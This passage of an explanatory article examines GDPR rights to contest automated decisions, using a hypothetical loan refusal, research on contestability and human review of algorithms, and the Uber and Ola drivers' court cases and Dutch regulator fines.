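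The regulators welcomed web search but noted that ChatGPT doesn't always use it. They had also found that GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5, which had no search feature, when asked the same questions. A person who wants privacy may therefore prefer a model that has no information about them to one that finds accurate information online.

Retrieval helps most when reliable pages about the person exist, and such pages are easy to find for notable people. Newspapers had no reason to report that Holmen had not killed anyone. His complaint acknowledges that web search has made the false story less likely to reappear, but when a search finds nothing about him, it helps only if the model then says it doesn't know who he is.

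## Contesting a decision and getting a human review

Correcting the false payment entry leaves the refusal in place. To get the refusal changed, the loan applicant needs Article 22(3) of the GDPR. It applies if software alone refused her and the lender relies on the contract or consent exception, and it gives her at least three safeguards:

- human intervention, so that an employee of the lender looks at her case;
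- a chance to express her point of view, for instance by telling the lender something that her file doesn't show;
- the right to contest the decision by arguing that it is wrong and should be overturned.

*The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2022) treats contestation as the core remedy of Article 22 and derives the need for transparency from it. The EU Court reasoned similarly when it held that people need an explanation to contest a decision. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* finds that the ruling helps people contest decisions but also hinders them, because it excludes in-depth technical information and makes trade secret claims burdensome to settle.

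The GDPR's general rules on when and how a controller must answer a request also apply when a loan applicant contests an automated decision or asks for a human review. According to the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should also consider anything the applicant supplies. But the regulation doesn't set a deadline for her objection, list grounds that would oblige the lender to change its decision, or specify who has to prove what.

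### How an appeal could work

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort the possible designs by two questions. One is whether lawmakers fix the procedure in advance, which they call a rule, or leave the details to others, which they call a standard. The other is whether the law also gives people substantive grounds for a challenge. A law on loan refusals could take any of four forms:

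| | Procedure left open | Procedure fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No grounds listed | Applicants may contest a refusal. | Applicants may contest a refusal within 60 days, and the lender must answer within 30. |
| Grounds listed | Applicants may contest a refusal that relies on wrong or irrelevant data. | Applicants may contest such a refusal within 60 days, and the lender must answer within 30. |

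Article 22(3) resembles the top left cell, an open right to contest a decision. This openness suits an article that has to cover decisions about loans, jobs and blocked accounts, but it lets each company design the process for handling complaints against itself.

The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 sets a fixed procedure for disputing credit card bills in the United States and defines the errors customers can dispute. A customer has 60 days from the first bill containing an error to write to the card company, identifying the account, the amount and the reason for the complaint. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, it must either correct the bill or investigate and explain in writing why it considers the bill right. The customer can ask for copies of the documents behind that conclusion. The errors covered include a charge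 the customer did not make, goods that never arrived and a payment the company failed to record.

While the company investigates, the customer may withhold the disputed amount, and the company may not report it as overdue. A company that breaks the procedure forfeits up to $50 of the disputed amount, even if the bill was right. These rules give the company a reason to answer quickly. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, goes without the money until the lender replies, so a law that copied only the deadlines would put less pressure on the lender. The act also deals mostly with errors that a document can settle. A similar list of errors for loans would cover a missed payment recorded by mistake, but it would be harder to write one for disputed predictions.

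*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a sequence, proposed by Lyons and colleagues, that suits automated decisions better. The company makes the decision, notifies the person, tells them they can contest it, explains it, offers a way to object, and then reviews it. Beforehand, the company has to settle what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review they get. A refusal letter that doesn't say how to object breaks the sequence before the review.

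### Contestation and recourse

An applicant who is refused can either contest the decision or seek recourse, which means accepting the refusal and trying to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that people can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" loosely to include reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision.

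A person needs different information to contest a decision than to seek recourse, meaning a better result next time. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have got the job with one more year of experience, or if he were white. Advice on recourse would mention the experience, because he can gain more of it. Only the counterfactual about race gives him grounds to contest the decision, and the employer has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

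### Which decisions are wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead a company, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. A lender, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aims, whether or not those are fair.

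Nobody knows at the time of the decision who will repay, so Freiesleben and colleagues add a weaker standard. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's features and from the threshold the lender has chosen. Suppose 60 out of 100 people with the same income, the same time at their address and no missed payments would repay. With a threshold of 0.5, approving all 100 is epistemically correct, although 40 of the approvals will be normatively incorrect because those people won't repay.

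The lender's decision can fall short of the epistemic standard because its model only estimates the true probability and its file may contain the wrong features.

### Why an odd explanation isn't enough

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three common explanation methods, an explanation that clashes with common sense shows that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case. The clash does not prove that the decision itself was wrong.

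A lender might refuse someone with an income of 42.4 thousand and give him the counterfactual explanation that 42.5 thousand would have been enough. Applicants with those two incomes should surely get the same answer, so one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the mistake may be approving the applicant with 42.5 thousand, in which case the lender should refuse both.

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's scores for slight variations of a person's data. If LIME showed that extra income lowered an applicant's score, she could object that earning more should never count against anyone. If she is right, and the simple formula matches the model closely enough, the model's estimate is wrong for at least some data close to hers. The error might still be too small to change any decision.

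Anchors, another tool, looks for conditions that almost always lead to the same decision for similar people, such as "at least one missed payment and under two years at the address". The applicant may believe that a steady job is reason enough to lend to someone. If she is right, and enough people with steady jobs also meet the conditions for refusal, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about her.

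All three arguments also depend on the common-sense rule being right. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can sign the contract. Very high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, so a model that gives them a lower score may be correct.

The proofs are correct, but explanations are more useful in practice than the proofs suggest. An explanation that mentions the missed payment would show the applicant which entry to challenge. Huang and Grote point out that it takes more evidence to overturn a decision than to trigger a review. An odd explanation can be enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they identify three kinds.

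### Wrong feature values

The simplest way to contest a decision is to prove that the lender used wrong data and that the right data would have changed the outcome. If the applicant shows that she paid on time, her score under the lender's formula becomes 0.57, which is enough for approval. The lender could then reject her challenge only by questioning the formula it had used to refuse her.

This ground fails if the error did not change the decision. If she had earned 20 thousand, correcting the entry would have raised her score only to 0.48, and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data about them and to run a limited number of changed inputs through the model ("what-if" access).

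### Equally good models that disagree

Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices can lead to models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, a phenomenon known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose that the lender's training procedure, with one such choice made differently, had produced this formula:

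z = −0.8 + 0.04 × income − 0.4 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

For the applicant, with the false entry still in her file, the calculation runs:

z = −0.8 + 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.52

This model would approve her. If the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it uses, she lost the loan because of a choice that had nothing to do with her.

Freiesleben and colleagues use disagreement between models to calculate the minimum chance that a model is wrong about someone. Suppose a lender trains 20 models in the same way, and 13 refuse a loan applicant while 7 approve her. If she should get the loan, 13 models are wrong, and if she should not, 7 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 7 in 20 (35%) chance of misjudging her. The models must be a random sample, trained without regard to her data, because otherwise she could keep training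 models until one approved her.

The lender could reply that 35% is not the probability that her refusal was wrong, and that a majority vote of the 20 models would still refuse her. This is a good reason not to overturn the decision, but it doesn't justify denying her request for someone to look at her case again.

The lender could also point out that the second formula is more lenient. It gives every applicant a higher z, by 0.2 plus 0.4 for each missed payment, so it approves everyone the first formula approves and some others. But if the two formulas are right equally often, each must be right for half of the people on whom they disagree. Half of those extra applicants would then repay, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 has already accepted those odds.

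A better reply is that nobody knows whether the formulas are equally accurate for people like her. They disagree only about people the lender refuses, and the lender usually has no repayment records for those people, so it can't tell which formula is right. She could answer that the lender then can't defend its own choice either.

Multiplicity matters most when the data are correct and the score is close to the threshold. Once the lender removes the false entry, the first formula gives her 0.57 and the second 0.62, so both approve her and she doesn't need to argue from multiplicity.

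### Facts the model overlooked

Suppose instead that she really did miss the payment, but has savings at another bank that would cover the loan. The lender's formula doesn't include savings, so its refusal may be correct given the three features it uses, but incorrect once someone considers her savings.

Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the philosophical principle that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They also prove that extra information does not, on average, increase the number of mistakes made by a decision-maker who makes the best possible predictions. For government systems, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* similarly recommends letting people present relevant factors that the software left out, for example when they claim a disability benefit that the law grants on the basis of medical necessity.

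The lender could reply that it has no statistics on how savings affect repayment, so an employee would have to guess. It could also object that applicants will mention their savings but not money they owe to relatives. The second objection is valid, because the proof assumes that the decision-maker learns the extra fact whether it is good or bad. The lender could reduce this problem by asking everyone who appeals the same questions about savings and other debts.

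### Does the law already require this?

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strong for the data, which the applicant can get through an access request, and for overlooked facts, which she can raise when she expresses her point of view. For multiplicity, they read the right to an explanation as covering the uncertainty of the decision, and point out that recital 71 calls for measures to minimise errors. That reading is harder to defend, because the EU Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and models that the lender never used were not part of it.

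They also deliberately exclude some complaints from their framework, because it assesses the lender against the lender's own aims. If the statistics support the weights, it gives no grounds for a challenge to an applicant who thinks a missed payment counts for too much. It also excludes discrimination, which they treat as a separate, ethical ground for contesting a decision.

### Letting people question the model

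Huang and Grote find that a single counterfactual explanation often misses discrimination. A model might refuse an interview to a woman who isn't white, and still refuse her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, the employer would have to test every combination of changes. With three characteristics that each have one alternative, there are 7 combinations to test, and with six there are 63.

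They also discuss models that are reliable in general but wrong about one person. In their example, a hospital's software predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation "if you were not vegan, your risk would be lower" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

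A counterfactual may not mention the feature that is wrong, as in the lender example, so Huang and Grote want companies to show people the data and ask whether it is correct.

Their main proposal is to let people ask the model several questions of their own choosing, so that a company can no longer select only the explanations that suit it. Since most people don't know what to ask, a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help them, much as a doctor asks a patient about possible causes of a headache. The company could also publish a short document on how the model works and which features matter most on average.

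After seeing her three features, the loan applicant would need to ask only what her score would be with no missed payments. The answer would be 0.57.

The lender could object that a few more questions would reveal its formula. Anyone can convert a score back into z, and the formula contains four unknown numbers, so her own score and three well-chosen questions would be enough to calculate them, apart from rounding. The lender could protect itself by answering only "approved" or "refused", or by limiting the number of questions. Huang and Grote accept a limit, partly because repeated questions could also expose data about other people. A handful of questions would reveal much less about a formula with hundreds of features.

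The cost of case workers is a harder objection to answer. Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable, and they accept that knowing about a model can help people manipulate it, especially those who are already well off. For most lenders, showing applicants their data would be a cheaper first step and would catch errors like the one in this applicant's file.

### What makes a review meaningful

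An employee has to weigh whatever evidence the applicant brings. A review is meaningful only if that employee has enough information, competence, authority and time to change the outcome.

A reviewer needs more information than the score and the file, because the lender's own records contain the same mistake. A competent reviewer also knows that 0.38 is an estimate about a group of people.

An employee with formal authority to overturn a loan refusal may still hesitate to do so if approval requires a manager's signature, or if a default would count against them and a wrong refusal would not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An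 Amsterdam court has already found some of Uber's human checks to be little more than symbolic.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes how little time reviewers have at a Los Angeles court, though they check companies' claims and not an algorithm's output. In the cases studied, a company that had bought old debts sued someone, who usually never responded. The court receives up to 30,000 requests a year to rule for the company by default. Its lawyers spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages.

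The researchers trained law students to re-examine 188 cases that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim brought too late, and 10% should have led to a smaller award. In a sample of 92 requests, 6 had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked. The staff had the competence and authority to reject the defective requests but lacked the time.

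### Do reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

People who review an algorithm's output may accept it without enough checking (automation bias) or disregard it even when it is good (algorithm aversion). Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found signs of both in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident. If loan officers behave in the same way, the applicants with the lowest scores will get the most cursory reviews, including any whose scores are low because of a serious data error.

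The direction of the mistake also matters. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. The teachers also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other.

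When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it chose marks that were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair one. The gap was about 0.3 points (22%) larger for teachers who believed the mark came from an algorithm. When the mark was too generous, its believed source made no significant difference. This is discouraging for loan applicants, because a wrongful refusal is also a mistake on the harsh side. But each teacher reviewed a single exercise in a survey, with no real pupil affected, and might have taken more care at school.

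Other results suggest that distrust is more common than blind trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of a sample of the public and 3.9% of a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong advice, while about 45% of each showed algorithm aversion. The experiment did not measure whether people overlook problems that the AI does not mention.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on real admissions decisions at a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For those applicants, showing the higher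 score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Most of the arbitrary variation between the models therefore seems not to have affected the officers' decisions. However, the estimate is imprecise and compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter when only about 4% of applicants got in. The university also used the scores as one input among many, with no cut-off, so the finding may not apply to a lender whose employees see a refusal and have to justify overriding it.

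A field experiment on lending found that which of an algorithm's decisions people overrode mattered more than how many. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about the research, loan evaluators improved on the algorithm when they overrode it mainly where it seemed to contradict itself, but made worse decisions when they disagreed with it too often.

Human review helps less when the algorithm is biased. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. The study had 528 US participants and covered 16 occupations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

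Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice, and they followed it in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* describes three experiments in which 5,798 people made 115,960 decisions on financial support for locals and immigrants. The human overseers made more errors than the algorithm they supervised, and their political preferences influenced which errors they made.

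Older field studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a trial in which US judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues note that having the tool changed the judges' decisions little overall.

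Unlike most participants in the online experiments, the hotline staff and the admissions officers had other information about the person. This probably explains part of the difference, though the studies also differ in the stakes and in how the software presented its advice. In an appeal, the applicant can supply that information. The reviewers in these experiments were working through recommendations, not answering someone who had objected. A loan officer who has the applicant's bank statement has a much easier task than one who has to notice that something is wrong.

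### Making reviews better

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that public agencies monitor their reviewers. Random audits could reveal approvals made too quickly for anyone to have checked the case, and officials who never overrule the software. For the most important decisions, reviewers would have to write down their reasons.

Counting how often reviewers overrule the software shows whether they are checking its decisions only if there are enough cases. Suppose that 5% of the refusals people appeal are plainly wrong. A careful reviewer would still find nothing to overturn in ten cases about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In a hundred cases, the chance falls to about 0.6%, so a reviewer who overturns nothing is probably not checking the files. But a target for overrulings would be a mistake, because the loan evaluators did worse when they disagreed with the algorithm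 too much. A lender could get better evidence by adding files with known errors to the queue, as in the teachers' experiment.

There is some evidence that cheaper measures help. In the welfare experiments, rewarding accuracy and giving clearer instructions both reduced the overseers' errors, but the overseers remained less accurate than the algorithm. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who received a simple warning later said they had noticed errors in the AI's output, compared with 81.6% of the others. People who notice an error may still fail to correct it, however, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong.

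A more demanding approach redesigns what the reviewer sees. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that checks each legal requirement, recommends an answer, and quotes the passages in the file that support it. They trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They spotted 94% of the claims for too much money, compared with 61% for the unaided students, although the test contained only 18 such claims. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, they did slightly better than the assistant would have alone.

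The researchers think the quotes helped because people could verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves. The gains might differ for experienced court staff with four minutes a case. The design would make a lender's reviews quicker and easier to check. But in this applicant's case, an assistant that searches the lender's own file would accurately quote the false record of a missed payment, so the lender also has to ask her for evidence and make sure the reviewer reads it.

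## The Uber and Ola drivers' cases

Between 2020 and 2026, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the same rights as a group, whereas the refused loan applicant acts alone and her case depends on one false entry. Software chose the drivers' rides, set their fares and could cut off their accounts, and the drivers wanted to know how it did so.

### What the drivers asked for

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a newly founded British union, filed the first case against Uber in Amsterdam in July 2020 (Fortune, 2020). Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but Uber and Ola both control their drivers' data from the Netherlands. Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps app-based workers obtain their data, brought the cases in support of union members and a driver in Portugal, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

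Clifford Chance's *UK-based Uber drivers launch Dutch court proceedings to obtain Uber's algorithm* (2020) explains that the drivers wanted evidence that Uber was their employer, and not just a technology platform. If Uber's software decided who got which ride and at what price, that would support their argument that Uber directed their work.

The drivers asked Uber about three systems. The first was batched matching, which groups nearby drivers and passengers and finds the best pairings within each group. Uber listed the factors it uses, including location, direction of travel, traffic, expected arrival time and drivers' own preferences, as van Helden (2021) describes in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*. The system also stops pairing a driver with any passenger who has given that driver one star. The second was upfront pricing, which sets the fare before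 the ride, and the third was the calculation of average ratings.

The drivers wanted information from Ola about ride allocation, each driver's "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score". They also asked both companies for their data in a form a computer can process. Uber had given them only a general description of the data in a PDF, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

### The district court's rulings in 2021

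The Amsterdam district court decided the cases in March 2021. TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* reports that the court first dismissed two objections from Uber. It held that drivers from Britain and Portugal could sue in Amsterdam, and that they did not abuse their rights by requesting data collectively.

When ten drivers sued Uber for access to their data, the court mostly sided with the company, according to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*. It accepted that matching had some influence on drivers' work, but not enough to affect them significantly, so Uber did not have to explain it. Uber did have to disclose the ratings for individual trips, without identifying passengers.

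Three drivers had more success against Ola. The court found that Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings were automated decisions and ordered it to explain the logic behind them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that no Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before. Ola also had to give them access to the data it used for the earning profile and the fraud probability score, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*.

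In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' organisations object that the court wrongly made drivers prove they had been subject to an automated decision before they could demand information about it. This is a serious problem because the company has the evidence. A driver who gets few rides one evening can't tell whether the software ranked him low or the city was quiet.

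### What the Court of Appeal changed

The drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour on 4 April 2023. Metikoš (2023) notes in a legal commentary, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), that the court rejected only one driver's request. The table compares the original rulings with those on appeal.

| System | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
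|---|---|---|
| Uber's matching | No significant effect, so no explanation | Uber must explain it |
| Uber's upfront pricing | No explanation | Uber must explain it |
| Uber's ratings | Uber must disclose individual trip ratings | Uber must also explain the average |
| Ola's fraud probability score and earning profile | Ola must give access to the data behind them | Ola must explain them |
| Ola's ride allocation | No explanation | Ola must explain it |
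| Uber's deactivations for suspected fraud | Employees decided, so no explanation | No proven human review for three of four drivers |

The two courts mainly disagreed about the effect on drivers. A single pairing may be worth only a few euros, but the software makes that choice for every ride, and together those choices determine what a driver earns. The 2023 result therefore fits the purpose of Article 22 better.

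According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose the factors in each decision and, at an aggregated level, their respective weight. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. This goes well beyond a list of factors like the one Uber had already published, but a driver might learn that distance counts for more than ratings and still not know why a particular ride went to someone else.

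Uber had one month to provide the data, with a financial penalty if it was late. The court also ruled that a PDF is not a structured, machine-readable format. Drivers who want to analyse thousands of trips need files they can load into a program.

Both companies argued that explanations would expose their trade secrets. Dutch law lets a controller restrict access to protect the rights of others, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since Uber and Ola could give partial information and still protect their algorithms. The EU Court reached a similar conclusion two years later in the case about the €10 phone contract.

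The appeal court was less generous about which decisions the right covers, holding that companies must explain only those that fall under Article 22. Metikoš disagrees, because the words "at least in those cases" can also be read more broadly, and because Austria's data protection authority granted a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. He accepts that the court's reading is understandable, since the clause is unclear. Austria's highest administrative court has since also required a concrete automated decision, which gives the narrow reading more support than it had when he wrote.

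### Four drivers and a team in Kraków

Four other drivers had lost their accounts because Uber suspected them of fraud. According to van Helden, Uber accused them of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides. It told each of them that the decision was final.

Uber told the district court that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialised team then investigated and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted this as evidence of meaningful human intervention. It ordered Uber to share some of the data it had used against two of the drivers but awarded no damages, according to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*.

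The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the review had worked as Uber described. WageIndicator reports that Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but could not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had temporarily blocked an account and talked to the driver before deciding whether to close it. Turki adds that Uber had not shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

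The court therefore treated the deactivation of three of the four drivers as a solely automated decision. The exception appears to be the one driver whom Uber had told what they were accused of doing. The messages to the other three gave no details, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

A rule that two employees must agree doesn't establish what information they reviewed. If a faulty location signal had triggered the fraud warning, both employees in Kraków would have seen the same faulty signal, just as the lender's employee would see the false missed payment. The driver could have told them where the car was.

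The court ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the data behind the deactivations, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. As in the other cases, it did not let Uber withhold everything as a trade secret. But the case was about access to information, and the order did not restore the drivers' accounts.

Drivers in a separate case did win reinstatement in April 2021, when the district court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But this was a default judgment, made without hearing Uber's evidence, so it shows little about how such a claim would fare against a company that defended itself.

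### The French complaint

In 2020, 171 French Uber drivers went to a regulator instead. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on their behalf to the CNIL, the French supervisory authority. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped the drivers seek data about the decisions that affected their work.

Because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, the CNIL forwarded the complaint to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which started investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The Dutch authority went on to fine Uber three times:

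- €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly;
- €290 million in July 2024, for transferring drivers' data to the United States without the required safeguards;
- €824,990,000 in August 2026, for automated decisions about drivers.

Part of the first fine concerned the right of access. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) found that drivers had to go through too many steps in the app to reach the access request form, and that the wording of those steps did not lead them to it.

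The third fine covers deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the ones that the Dutch authority considered fully automated. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it detected signs of fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found no human involvement in any of these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them, and that Uber has since ended both violations.

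Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said drivers had suddenly lost their income through Uber. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," she added in a statement quoted by PPC Land (2026).

Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently closed such accounts without a human review. It also denies that software alone ever permanently deactivated a driver, including for low ratings.

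The first part of this defence is hard to reconcile with the 2023 appeal ruling. Uber had also claimed in that case that people reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud, but it failed to prove this for three drivers. The dispute over low ratings is still open. Uber may have better records for those cases, and the courts will have to examine them.

The company also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers whom the software suspended over suspected fraud. If those 126 were the only drivers affected, the fine would be about €6.5 million per driver. The Dutch authority has not published the total number affected.

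The size of the fine depends mostly on the size of the company. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the authority could have fined it up to about €1.78 billion. The actual fine was about 1.85% of turnover.

Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company is also contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 in which nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were being challenged, so Uber may pay much less than it has been fined.

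### What the drivers received

The first drivers waited from July 2020 to April 2023 for a court to order the explanations they had asked for, and Uber then did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The €584,000 equals 146 days at that rate. The ruling concerned two dismissed drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

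The French drivers had waited about six years by the time the Dutch authority announced the third fine, and some of the deactivations were eight years old. The CNIL informed them of the outcome, which officially confirmed that Uber had broken the law. They received no money, because a fine goes to the state. PersonalData.io told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to win compensation for drivers.

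An explanation three years later is of limited use to someone who has lost their income. It doesn't replace the lost earnings, and by then most drivers will have found other work. The cases were more useful to drivers who still use the apps, since Uber has stopped the practices that led to the fine. Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers, also stopped automatically revoking the licences of drivers accused, on the basis of facial recognition or location checks, of sharing their account. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights, credits Worker Info Exchange's research and litigation with that change.

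### Organisation, money and pooled data

Few drivers could have fought these cases on their own. The union had members with the same complaint, and Worker Info Exchange coordinated the claims. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who led the action, had already won a UK Supreme Court ruling in February 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), their Dutch lawyer, Anton Ekker, worked with Jacob Turner, a specialist in AI law. A grant from the Digital Freedom Fund helped pay for the litigation.

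Being organised also let the drivers keep going after they lost. If the ten drivers in the access case had accepted the 2021 ruling, Uber would never have had to explain its matching system. The academic chapter *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* calls the cases a prime example of workers using data rights to challenge an imbalance of power.

Worker Info Exchange also encouraged drivers to pool their data. It helps drivers send access requests, and the company sends the data directly to each driver. The driver then decides whether to add the data to a shared collection, which the organisation calls a data trust. The district court confirmed in 2021 that unions and other organisations may set up such collections.

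Pooling drivers' data matters because a single driver's file can't show how a pricing system treats people. If a driver earns less per hour than last year, the cause may be the software, the hours he works or the area he drives in. Someone with many drivers' records can compare people who work at similar times and places and check whether their earnings changed when the company changed its software.

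A lawsuit from 2026 relies on this kind of evidence. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for it since December 2020 in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom or five other European countries. It argues that Uber's automated pricing and ride allocation break Article 22, and that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data. It wants Uber to stop these practices, delete the data and pay compensation.

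WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, gives the first estimates of the damage. The consultancy Oxera calculated them from trip records that the foundation obtained through access requests. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% had lost income, with an average loss of £5,337 a year.

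These are preliminary figures that one side commissioned for a lawsuit. The drivers who shared their data may not be typical, since people who feel underpaid have more reason to take part. The Dutch figure also implies that about half of the drivers earned as much as before or more. Still, nobody outside Uber could have made such an estimate without the access requests.

The French drivers had a different kind of help, from a supervisory authority. Such an authority can demand internal records and examine four years of decisions across several countries, so its case does not depend on what each driver can prove. The investigation required little from the drivers, but they had no control over its pace.

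### Rerunning the cases under the Digital Omnibus

In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposed changes to four past workplace disputes, including the Uber and Ola cases. All four had ended in enforcement or a successful claim.

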